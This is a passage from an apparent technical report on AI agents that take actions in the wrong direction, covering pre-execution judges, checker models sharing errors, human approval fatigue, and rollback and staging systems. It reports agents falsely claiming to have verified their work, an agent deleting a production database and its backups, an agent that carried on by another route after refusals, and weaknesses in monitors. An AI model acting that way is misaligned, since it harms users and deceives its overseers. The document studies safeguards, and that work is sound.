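Many developers cannot change the tools their agents use, because another company owns them, but they can sometimes put a small program between the agent and the tool. For a service that offers only a toggle, this program would accept "set to on", read the current state, and press the toggle only if the service is off. The model would no longer need to compare the current state with the desired one. But if someone else turns the service on after the program reads the state and before it presses the toggle, the program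 will turn the service off, and only the service's owner can fix this. The program also needs a reliable way to read the state. If it has to use a model to interpret a screenshot, it will be prone to the same misreadings that cause errors with phone switches.

Training a model to use the old interface is another option, but the gains may not survive a later change to the tools. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested a training method called Gorilla on the small Llama model. Gorilla reduced tool-selection errors from 22.7 to 13.2 per cent with the original tools, but increased them from 50.4 to 58.9 per cent with renamed tools. The paper's own method, which avoids this trade-off, uses the model's internal activations to detect when a tool list conflicts with the model's habits, then strengthens the model's attention to the names and descriptions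 in the list. It reduced errors by an average of 23.6 percentage points across all versions of the tools. It requires access to the model's internals, so developers who use a closed model cannot apply it themselves.

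## Checking an action's direction before it runs

Even a well-designed tool will carry out a valid call that acts in the wrong direction. In a pre-execution check, a program, a model or a person tests the proposed call, and the harness runs it only if it passes. The errors a check can catch depend first on the information it has. To recognise that `money_transfer` is the wrong response to "request $30 from Daniel", it needs both the call and the request. To recognise that a toggle would turn off a backup that should stay on, it also needs the backup's current state.

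| Check | Information it works from | Could it stop the $30 payment? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The call, and sometimes the current state | Only if a rule restricts such payments anyway | It can't interpret the request |
| Model judge | The call, the user's messages and anything else the developer includes | Yes | It may make the same error as the agent |
| Structured comparison | The call, the request, the tool's description, earlier results and the agent's plan | Yes, if the plan is right | A wrong plan can justify a wrong call |
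| Person | Whatever the approval prompt shows, plus what the person wants | Yes, if the prompt makes the direction clear | People stop reading the prompts |

Fixed rules work best for prohibitions. If a user forbids deletions, a rule in the harness that rejects every delete command still works after compaction, when the model may have lost the instruction. A rule could also compare an action's direction with the user's choice if that choice reached the harness without passing through the model, for example from a "buy" button. But when a user types a request in ordinary language, a model usually has to interpret it.

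Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that combines rules with a model judge. The rules first let through tools that can't change anything and edits to files within the project. A separate model then judges the remaining calls, such as operating system commands. It gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text or the results of its tools. Anthropic removed the text so that the agent couldn't persuade the judge to accept a bad call, and the results because an attacker can plant instructions in them. When Anthropic put both back, the judge did worse on a set of real actions that went beyond what users wanted.

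The judge compares the call with the user's own words, so an agent that has misread "request" as "send" cannot pass on its misreading. But without the tool results, the judge may have no evidence that the backup is already on, and so no reason to block the toggle. A judge that did receive a screenshot could misread the switch just as the agent did. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the judge now gets state information in one case, receiving the status of a code repository before a command that could discard unsaved changes.

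In tests of the original version, the judge blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real calls by Anthropic's staff, which the company treats as false alarms. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) is not consent to overwrite the shared history of the code. These actions went beyond the request rather than reversing it, so the 17 per cent figure does not measure how often the judge misses inversions.

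### ProvenanceGuard, step by step

She and colleagues built ProvenanceGuard, which replaces the judge's single verdict with a series of narrower questions. It requires every part of a tool call to have a source in the user's request, the tool's documentation or the results of earlier calls. Tools that only read data skip the check. Any other call must pass three steps, and the system blocks it at the first one it fails so that the agent can ask the user.

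ProvenanceGuard first uses a model to check whether the tool's documented function is relevant to the current subtask in the agent's plan. If the subtask is "request $30 from Daniel", a call to `money_transfer` should fail this check because the tool's documentation describes sending money.

In the second step, a model checks the call's arguments. It separates those that should come from the context, such as a recipient or an amount, from text the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email. It then looks for evidence in the context for each argument that should come from there. The evidence doesn't have to match word for word. An amount of $1,700 can follow from two months' rent at $850, but if the user wrote $30, nothing supports $300. The model also has to confirm that the call, with these arguments, can accomplish the subtask. If a single tool handles both directions, this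 step would have to catch `action="revoke"` where the user wanted `"grant"`.

In the last step, a model checks whether the context allows only one reasonable action. An instruction to "handle" a payment request allows more than one, so the system blocks the call. The model doesn't receive the proposed call here, because it might otherwise produce a justification for it.

The formal definition by She and colleagues requires the subtask to contribute to the user's request, but ProvenanceGuard as built accepts the agent's subtask and checks only whether the tool fits it. Suppose the agent misreads the request and plans to "send Daniel $30". The payment tool fits that plan, and the request supplies the name and the amount. The last step might not help either, because it checks how many actions are reasonable, not whether the proposed one is among them. ProvenanceGuard is therefore better suited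 to catching slips than mistakes. She and colleagues acknowledge this limit and considered having the system work out its own plan, but that would take longer and could introduce new errors.

### How well it worked

She and her colleagues tested 11 models as checkers on recorded runs from two benchmarks. WorkBench, a set of office tasks, supplied 62 runs in which GPT-4 made a change that differed from the correct sequence of actions, and 326 in which it completed at least part of the task correctly. For Agent-SafetyBench, they recorded GPT-5's behaviour on cases in which an agent is likely to act without the information it needs. They labelled these runs by hand, 148 as misaligned (with at least one action that departed from what the user wanted) and 34 as aligned.

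The study compared ProvenanceGuard with a plain judge, which received definitions of misalignment and gave one verdict. It also tested putting all the questions about provenance into a single prompt. The table shows averages over the 11 models, in per cent.

| | Plain judge | Single prompt about provenance | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3 | 14.7 | 2.1 |
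| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4 | 20.9 | 18.7 |
| Aligned runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9 | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2 | 36.8 | 13.0 |

The study reports these figures for all misaligned calls and doesn't separate out inverted ones. The drop to 2.1 per cent mostly concerns vague requests, which the third step was designed to handle. WorkBench is a better guide to inversions because its errors involve wrong tools and wrong arguments, though these include wrong recipients as well as wrong directions. ProvenanceGuard still missed almost one in five misaligned runs on WorkBench.

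The choice of model greatly affected how many errors were missed. ProvenanceGuard missed 0.3 per cent of the misaligned WorkBench runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 51.0 per cent with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5 missed fewer as a plain judge (2.3 per cent) than within ProvenanceGuard (7.4 per cent), partly because it interrupted more runs in general. As a plain judge it interrupted 45.2 per cent of the successful runs, compared with 13.2 per cent within ProvenanceGuard.

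The test included only 34 aligned runs, so the rise in interruptions from 10.9 to 14.5 per cent could be real or due to chance. Neither benchmark recorded the agents' plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them from the request, the earlier steps and the proposed call. A real agent's plan may contain the misreading that led to the wrong call, in which case ProvenanceGuard could do worse than it did here.

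The extra steps add little expense or delay for important actions. ProvenanceGuard made an average of 3.6 model calls per run and cost about $0.011, compared with $0.003 for the plain judge. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a fast model, it took 2.9 seconds.

### When the checker repeats the error

A checker that misses 10 per cent of errors will cut an agent's error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent only if the agent's errors are no harder to notice than others. If the agent and the checker misread the same phrase in the same way, the checker will not catch the error.

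Swain and Guttmann address this problem in their handbook for nuclear plants, where one worker often checks another. They define five levels of dependence between two tasks. Each level has a formula for the chance of failing the second task after failing the first, based on *N*, the chance of failing the second task when the two are independent. The table applies these formulas to an agent that errs in 1 per cent of cases and a checker with *N* = 0.1.

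| Dependence | Chance that the checker misses an error | With *N* = 0.1 | Errors that get through, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 0.10 per cent |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 0.15 per cent |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.23 | 0.23 per cent |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 0.55 per cent |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 per cent |

Under high dependence, a check that would otherwise remove nine errors in ten removes fewer than half. Improving the checker hardly helps, because cutting *N*, the miss rate of an independent check, from 0.1 to 0.01 only lowers the actual miss rate from 55 to 50.5 per cent. Reducing the dependence from high to low, with *N* still at 0.1, would lower it to 14.5 per cent. Swain and Guttmann chose the formulas so that the three middle levels of dependence would fall about 5, 15 and 50 per cent of the way from independence to certain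 failure, so the formulas should not be read as laws of behaviour.

Their example of a tax return shows what raises or lowers dependence. A person who adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same way is likely to repeat any error, so dependence is high. Adding the column from bottom to top the second time makes dependence low, and after 24 hours the second calculation is practically independent of the first. But if the person has misread an ambiguous instruction on the form, waiting doesn't help, because they will probably misread it the same way again. An accountant who works from a client's believable but incorrect records depends on them completely.

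An agent's checks can fail in similar ways. If a request is ambiguous, the same model may misread it again when asked to check it. A check that relies on the agent's plan, as ProvenanceGuard does, can miss the error when the plan itself is wrong.

Swain and Guttmann also expected human checkers to be much less reliable than the people they check. Drawing on studies of industrial inspection, they ordinarily assumed that a checker is ten times as likely to miss an incorrect action as the person doing the task was to make the error, up to a maximum probability of 0.9. They also estimated that a maintenance worker misses half of all reversed valves. Adding more checkers brings diminishing returns. In one experiment with electronics inspectors, the first inspection found 45 per cent of the defects, the next two found about 15 per cent more each, and inspections after the sixth found almost nothing.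 For routine plant work, the handbook assumes no benefit from checkers beyond the second.

### How often different models make the same errors

Using a second model to check an action makes most sense if its errors differ from the agent's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, so improving models may not make them better at checking one another.

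More recent papers report similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, while the paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

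These figures can't be put into the handbook's formulas. The multiple-choice studies measure how often two wrong answers match, but wrong answers always match when there are only two directions. A developer needs to know how often the checker is also wrong when the agent is wrong. Nobody seems to have measured this for inverted calls.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, such as mathematics and general knowledge. Models improved results more by checking answers from another model family than by checking their own answers or those of closely related models. Stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that all six models it tested on medical images accepted their own errors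 more readily than those of other models.

A checker from a different company is therefore a better choice than a second copy of the agent, although its errors are probably still far from independent of the agent's. Giving the checker a different task might help more, just as a person can check a sum by adding the column upwards. One model, without access to the request, could describe what a call would do, and another could compare that description with what the user wrote. This is an inference from the handbook and has not been tested on inverse pairs.

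### What people approve

Only the person who gave an instruction knows what they meant by it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed 15 agent systems and found that most use this knowledge by asking the person to approve one command or call at a time.

Claude Code's users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic first reported an acceptance rate of 93 per cent, then 97 per cent in August 2026. These rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans, so they may look more closely at a whole plan, or at a set of staged changes, than at a single command. But a plan to "request $30" would look correct even if the agent later called the wrong tool.

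Anthropic ran an experiment that gives better evidence. Its 1,053 paid testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it would measure. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while auto mode's judge blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

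The company was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. None of the commands is described as an inversion. A reversed action may be harder to notice than a dangerous one, because a command like `grant_access` does not look alarming.

The results also suggest that having a person check commands as well as the judge would have helped very little. Of the 116 commands that the judge allowed, the testers stopped six, or 5 per cent. If their decisions had been independent of the judge's, they would have stopped about 16, based on their overall rate of 13.6 per cent. The commands that the judge missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which is the kind of dependence that Swain and Guttmann's model describes.

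Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated prompts, also leads people to turn the prompts off. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, weaknesses in user review contributed to the problems described in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for a proper decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

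Reducing the number of prompts is not enough to solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and someone approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

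### Reading back the result

A better prompt might help people notice a wrong direction. Aviation has long used a method called read-back, in which a pilot repeats an instruction from air traffic control and the controller listens for any difference. If the controller says "descend" and the pilot repeats "climb", the controller can correct the pilot before the aircraft climbs.

Read-back tests how the pilot understood the instruction, but not what the pilot then does. A pilot can repeat an altitude correctly and enter a different one. Similarly, an agent can write "I will request $30 from Daniel" and then call `money_transfer`. To catch that slip, the approval prompt has to describe the call itself, and preferably the state that would result from it. Suppose an agent is about to revoke Maria's access to the payroll folder when the user asked it to grant access. Here are two possible prompts:

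- "The agent wants to update Maria's access to the payroll folder. Allow?"
- "Maria has no access to the payroll folder now. After this action, Maria will still have no access. Allow?"

The first is accurate whether the agent grants or revokes access, so a careful reader could still approve the wrong call. The second exposes the error whether the agent misread the request or chose the wrong tool.

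A program should write the second prompt from the call and the current state, using a fixed template. If the agent writes the prompt, it may describe what the agent was supposed to do instead of what the call will do. For a similar reason, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that an approval prompt show the harness's warning before the model's description, since a model can give a reassuring reason for a dangerous command.

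*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of such prompts. The researchers asked 80 people to approve or reject proposed actions, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. For example, an agent allowed to send an auditor only summary totals might attach a file built from the raw invoices. Each participant used one of four kinds of prompt.

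| Prompt | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 per cent | 91.7 per cent | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact arguments | 43.3 per cent | 90.0 per cent | 23.4 seconds |
| With the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5 per cent | 87.5 per cent | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2 per cent | 85.8 per cent | 33.2 seconds |

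Comparing the last two rows separates the effect of stating the consequence from the effect of giving more information. After statistical adjustment, stating the consequence was associated with 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Stating the consequence may therefore help, but the result is also consistent with no effect. Giving people the facts produced the larger improvement, from 55.0 to 32.5 per cent.

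Some of the harmful actions could be recognised from the call alone, as a payment in the wrong direction could be. Participants approved 7 of 40 such actions even when the consequence was stated. Half the proposals in the study were harmful, whereas real users meet wrong actions far less often and have much less reason to expect them.

### Why rare errors produce mostly false alarms

When errors are rare, even an accurate check raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them go in the wrong direction. A check that wrongly flags 5 per cent of the correct actions will produce 0.05 × 9,990, or about 500, false alarms. If it also catches nine of the ten errors, about one alarm in 57 will be real. The table shows how this result changes with the false alarm rate.

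| False alarm rate | False alarms | Inversions caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 500 | 9 | 1.8 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 100 | 9 | 8.3 per cent |
| 0.4 per cent | 40 | 9 | 18 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 10 | 9 | 47 per cent |

A user who has dismissed 56 false alarms in a row is likely to dismiss the next one too. A check that sends the user too many alarms can therefore recreate the fatigue it was supposed to relieve.

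Lowering the false alarm rate usually means missing more errors. Auto mode's judge has a quick first stage that tends to block and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls and missed 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent.

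Checking fewer calls avoids this trade-off. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 actions have an inverse, and all ten errors are among them. Checking only those 500 would raise about 25 false alarms at the same 5 per cent rate and still catch nine errors, so about one alarm in four would be real. The harness needs a way to identify calls that have an inverse, which is another reason for developers to label them.

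The harness can also send an alarm to the agent before it involves the user. When auto mode blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and tries something else, and the harness turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Most false alarms then lead to a retry instead of interrupting the user. If the agent chose the wrong tool by an occasional slip, it may well choose the right one the second time. An agent that has misread the request will probably try the same thing again, perhaps by a route that the check doesn't cover. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, then found that it carried on using another approach.

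## Undoing a wrong-direction action

Calling the opposite tool may not fully undo a wrong-direction action, because things can change between the two calls. An agent that sold an asset by mistake can buy it back, but the price may have moved. If it granted access, it can revoke it, but people may already have read things they shouldn't have. Other programs may also have made their own changes in the meantime.

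### Three repairs

Suppose a user holds 200 shares and asks for 100 more, but the agent sells 100. The user should now hold 300 shares but holds 100. If the agent calls the opposite tool with the same number, "buy 100", the user only gets back to 200. To reach 300, the agent has to buy 200 shares at the new price. If the shares cost $50 when the agent sold and $52 when it makes the repair, the user receives $5,000 and then pays $10,400. The user has paid a net $5,400 for 100 shares that should have cost $5,000. The error costs 200 × (new price − old price), plus fees and any tax on the sale. If the price has fallen, the user gains by the same formula.

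Suppose the user wants to make sure that Maria cannot open the payroll folder. She already has no access, but the agent grants it. Revoking access two hours later restores the original permission, but if Maria opened the salary list in the meantime, she still knows what it contains and keeps any copy she downloaded. To find out whether revoking access fully undid the mistake, someone has to check the folder's access log.

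Deletion is different because it has no true inverse. A tool that creates files can restore a deleted file's name, but the contents have to come from a copy. In the 290 reports of misused files, 40 per cent of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable.

Default settings often determine whether a copy of the lost data exists. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* tested six small open models on tasks in which they could easily destroy data, using nine database systems with their default settings. Apache Cassandra saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, which let the researchers undo every loss of protected rows in 432 trials. On MySQL and SQLite, 15 per cent of trials ended in permanent loss. The MySQL figure may be too high, because the test setup had purged a log that could have helped to rebuild the data. When the researchers ran scripted mistakes on four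 systems with the vendors' minimum backup setup, they recovered all the protected rows.

The copy also has to be somewhere the agent can't delete it. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent losses, the agent destroyed only a backup of the orders table, which was stored next to the original. The same study describes an incident at PocketOS in April 2026, in which a coding agent deleted the storage volume that held both the production database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own backups.

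### Rollback, compensation and staging

There are three ways to deal with a wrong-direction action. Rollback restores the earlier state from a record of it. Compensation uses a new action, such as a refund, to offset the old one, but may not fully restore the earlier state. Staging holds changes back until someone accepts them, so that person can reject a wrong one before it takes effect.

| Wrong action | Rollback | Compensation | Staging |
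|---|---|---|---|
| Sold 100 shares instead of buying 100 | Possible only if the broker cancels the trade | Buy 200 at the new price | Hold the order until the user confirms it |
| Granted access to the payroll folder | Restores the permission but not the secrecy | Revoke access and deal with whatever Maria read | Keep the grant inactive until someone approves it |
| Deleted a file | Restore it from a copy | Write it again | Hide the file from the agent but keep it on the disk |

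*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever makes the repair must be able to write that state back without another person's help. Nobody outside may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The payroll folder meets the third condition only until Maria opens it. An agent that revokes its own permission to manage access fails the second condition because it needs someone else to restore the permission, even though the setting itself is trivial to change back.

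Few tools that change something seem to meet all three conditions. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers. Of the 203 that do more than read, they labelled 31 as exactly restorable and 115 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft. In most of the others, Sufi put the tool in a class that is harder to undo, so fewer than 31 may well be exactly restorable.

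Even a successful rollback can destroy someone else's work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, another writer changed a different paragraph, and the researchers then restored the saved copy. This erased the other writer's change in all four test files, while a merge that removed only the agent's edit preserved it in all four. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so a person could resolve the conflict.

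An undo command can also reverse the wrong action. Git, a program that records successive versions of code, has a command that steps back one version. Waghmare and Sufi used it to undo an agent's change after a colleague had added a newer one. As designed, the command removed the latest version from the branch, which was the colleague's, and left the agent's in place. It is safer to work out how the current state differs from the intended one and correct that difference, as with the 200 shares.

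*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can fail like any other tool call. Suppose the agent buys the 200 shares but the confirmation never arrives. If it tries again, the user ends up with 500 shares instead of 300. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with two small Llama models on 12 office and software tasks. In each trial, an action went through but its confirmation was lost. When the harness simply retried, the action happened more than once in 53 per cent of trials.

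Attaching an identifier to each request, so that the service can recognise a repeat, lowered this only to 45 per cent. It eliminated duplicates on the three tasks where the service tracked identifiers, but half of the services had no protection against repeats. An agent repairing a trade should therefore check the holding again before it retries.

Staging avoids these problems as long as nothing leaves the staging area. It can also be used for actions other than file changes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Cordon, which holds an agent's outward actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing them. Once they are released, undoing them depends on the service that received them. Delay can also do harm, since a share's price can move while an order to buy it waits in the outbox. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only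 27 of 435 works on long-running agents.

### How YoloFS stages file changes

Files on a user's own computer are well suited to staging, because usually nobody else needs to see a change until it is final. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between a coding agent and the user's real files.

When the agent writes, renames or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate area and leaves the original untouched. The agent sees the files as if the change had gone through, so it can carry on and run its tests. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, modified or deleted. If the agent spots a mistake in the list, it can return to an earlier snapshot, an operation called "travel". YoloFS keeps the abandoned version too, in case going back was the mistake. At the end, the user reviews the net changes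 and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent cannot commit its own changes. Reading a password cannot be undone, so YoloFS can also stop the agent from opening a sensitive file until the user agrees.

To test this, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage. In one, a program meant to check code for errors deletes source files. They gave the tasks to Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and did not prompt it to look for damage. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 of the 11 tasks. Without YoloFS, it let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user first in the remaining one.

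In the remaining three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this for normal behaviour. An installation script overwrote the project's settings with defaults, and the agent judged the result safe. A program meant to fix configuration files reset them, and the agent took the resets for the expected fixes. YoloFS still held all the changes, so a user could have rejected them.

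These three cases are probably the better guide to wrong-direction actions. In the other eight, the damage came from a misleading script and clashed with what the agent was trying to do. But if an agent has misread "keep the drafts" as "delete the drafts", a list of deleted drafts will look right to it. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. In a large project, the user would more often have to make the decision. One list at the end of a session should cause less approval fatigue than a prompt for every command, but the study did not test whether people read the list carefully.

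YoloFS did not interfere with routine work. On 112 tasks, each a single file operation such as copying or searching, Claude Code succeeded 99 per cent of the time with YoloFS and 98 per cent without it. It had to stop for the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 without it. Codex, with its own sandbox, also averaged 0.4 stops and completed every task. The YoloFS average excludes the final review, so it understates how much user attention YoloFS requires.

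YoloFS protects only the filesystem, so it cannot undo the action if the agent sends Daniel $30 or changes Maria's permissions on a remote server.

### Asking first whether an action can be undone

For actions on outside systems, a harness can at least check in advance whether an action can be reversed. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a check that vetoes a tool call if it can't find an acceptable way to reverse the call. The check relies on a catalogue, written by hand for each set of tools, that sorts the effects of every state-changing tool into five types.

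| Type of effect | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | Granting and revoking a permission | The author's confidence in the entry, up to 1 |
| It can be undone while some condition holds | Changing the baggage on a flight reservation | The same, or 0 if the condition fails |
| Another tool offsets it at a loss | Changing flights and paying a price difference | Confidence × (1 − loss) |
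| It uses up something irreplaceable | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | Emailing a certificate to a customer | 0 |

(The permission example is not from the study.) The difference between an exact reversal and compensation can be small. Kang and colleagues count cancelling a flight and booking it again as compensation because the new booking gets a new reservation number.

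When an agent proposes a call, POLAR reads the current state from the database and searches the catalogue for a way to undo the call. If the agent proposes several calls, POLAR starts with the last and works backwards to build a sequence of undo steps. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step makes the whole sequence score 0. POLAR vetoes the call if the score is below 0.80 or if no complete sequence exists. For example, an offsetting action with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes, but with a loss of 0.2 it scores 0.76 and fails. POLAR doesn't test the undo steps, so the accuracy of the score depends on the accuracy of the catalogue.

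Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The table shows how much POLAR changed each agent's average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
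| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

POLAR helped in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models improved but the two strongest got worse. On retail tasks, five of the six got worse. There, POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations because they have effects outside the system. Customers often want these, so many of the blocks may have stopped legitimate requests.

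The airline gains may have little to do with the search for an inverse. In a separate comparison with Qwen3 8B, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact reversals. The airline catalogue contains none, so this version vetoed almost every change. It raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent that makes many wrong changes can apparently score higher just by making fewer changes. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

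Most of the effort goes into writing the catalogue, and Kang and colleagues did not measure how long that took. Somebody who knows the tools has to classify each one that can change anything, estimate the losses, and update the entries when the tools change. If an entry records a way to undo an action but omits an irreversible side effect, POLAR may approve a call that it should block. Running the check adds little overhead by comparison, since it needs no extra model calls.

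A more basic problem with inverse pairs is that POLAR scores actions on whether they can be reversed, so those with an exact inverse score highest. If the agent revokes Maria's access when the user wanted it granted, the catalogue lists granting access as the exact inverse, and the call goes through. Allowing the call is reasonable only if someone later notices that Maria is locked out.

### Whether agents notice

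A wrong-direction call usually returns "success" because the tool did what the call specified, so the result doesn't reveal the error. Tests of repair can miss this difficulty if they start after the error has been discovered. For example, *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents 50 tasks in which an agent has to recover from a harmful state, but assumes that something else has already detected the harm.

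Agents catch many of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs on desktop and web tasks and found 1,403 errors, of which the agents resolved 725 (52 per cent) without help. The rate was 55 per cent on desktop tasks and 33 per cent for a GPT-5 agent on web tasks. In 172 of the 725 cases, the agent showed no sign of recognising the error and got past it while continuing the task.

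Many of these errors hindered the agent. In one run, an agent booking a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar and recognised the problem a step later. But a wrong-direction action may not hinder the agent at all. After selling the shares, the agent can go straight on to write its summary. The 52 per cent figure is therefore probably too optimistic for such actions, although Duan and colleagues didn't count them separately.

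In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) made one tool fail in each of about 1,300 runs and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3 per cent of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, but in 58.8 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem 26.8 per cent of the time when nothing was wrong. Models that reason before answering noticed failures somewhat less often than their ordinary counterparts. Telling models to check every result made no clear difference in the one pair that received this instruction.

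An inverted call should be harder to notice than Kraishan's quiet failures. His tools returned false values, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. If an agent revokes access when asked to grant it and the tool replies "access revoked", the reply is true and looks wrong only when compared with the request.

An operator who learns of errors only from the agent will miss many of them. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 coding tasks that an agent running on Kimi K3 had failed. The agent wrote a final report in 35 of them, and each time it stated that it had verified all the requirements. In the database study, agents left no usable account of the damage in at least 20 per cent of the trials where they caused some, mostly because they ran out of turns first.

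### Comparing the result with the request

The more reliable method is to read the actual state after the action and compare it with what the user asked for. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) compared ways of deciding whether an agent had finished. Accepting the agent's own report led to 21 false completions in 56 trials. Checking the actual state when the agent reported finishing led to one. In four of the 21 cases, the agent had looked at something but mistook a parent folder's total for the file it was supposed to check.

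Forcing the agent to measure its work can help where asking did not. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents built objects in computer-aided design software. They wrongly claimed success in 22 of 156 attempts when they worked in a single pass, and in 5 of 156 when they had to measure the object before claiming to be done.

A separate checker may do better still, because it hasn't followed the agent's reasoning. In *RUIBench* (2026), Claude Code and Codex controlled robots, and claimed success in 82.1 and 70.9 per cent of their failed attempts, respectively. A fresh model, shown only the final camera images that the agents had already received, recognised 70.2 per cent of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9 per cent of Codex's.

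*StateAct* (2026) builds this separation into the harness. When the agent reports that it has finished, an independent checker receives the user's original instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's plan, history or reasons. The checker looks for the requested result on the machine and can send the agent back up to three times. As with the judge in Claude Code's auto mode, withholding the agent's reasoning stops it from passing a misreading on to the checker.

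When a request changes an amount, the harness has to record the starting state before the agent acts, because the original instruction and the final state may not be enough to detect an error. In the share example, the user wrote "buy 100 shares" and the account now holds 100 shares. Without a record that the account started with 200, a checker could easily mark the action as correct. The starting state isn't needed to check a request such as "make sure the backup is on".

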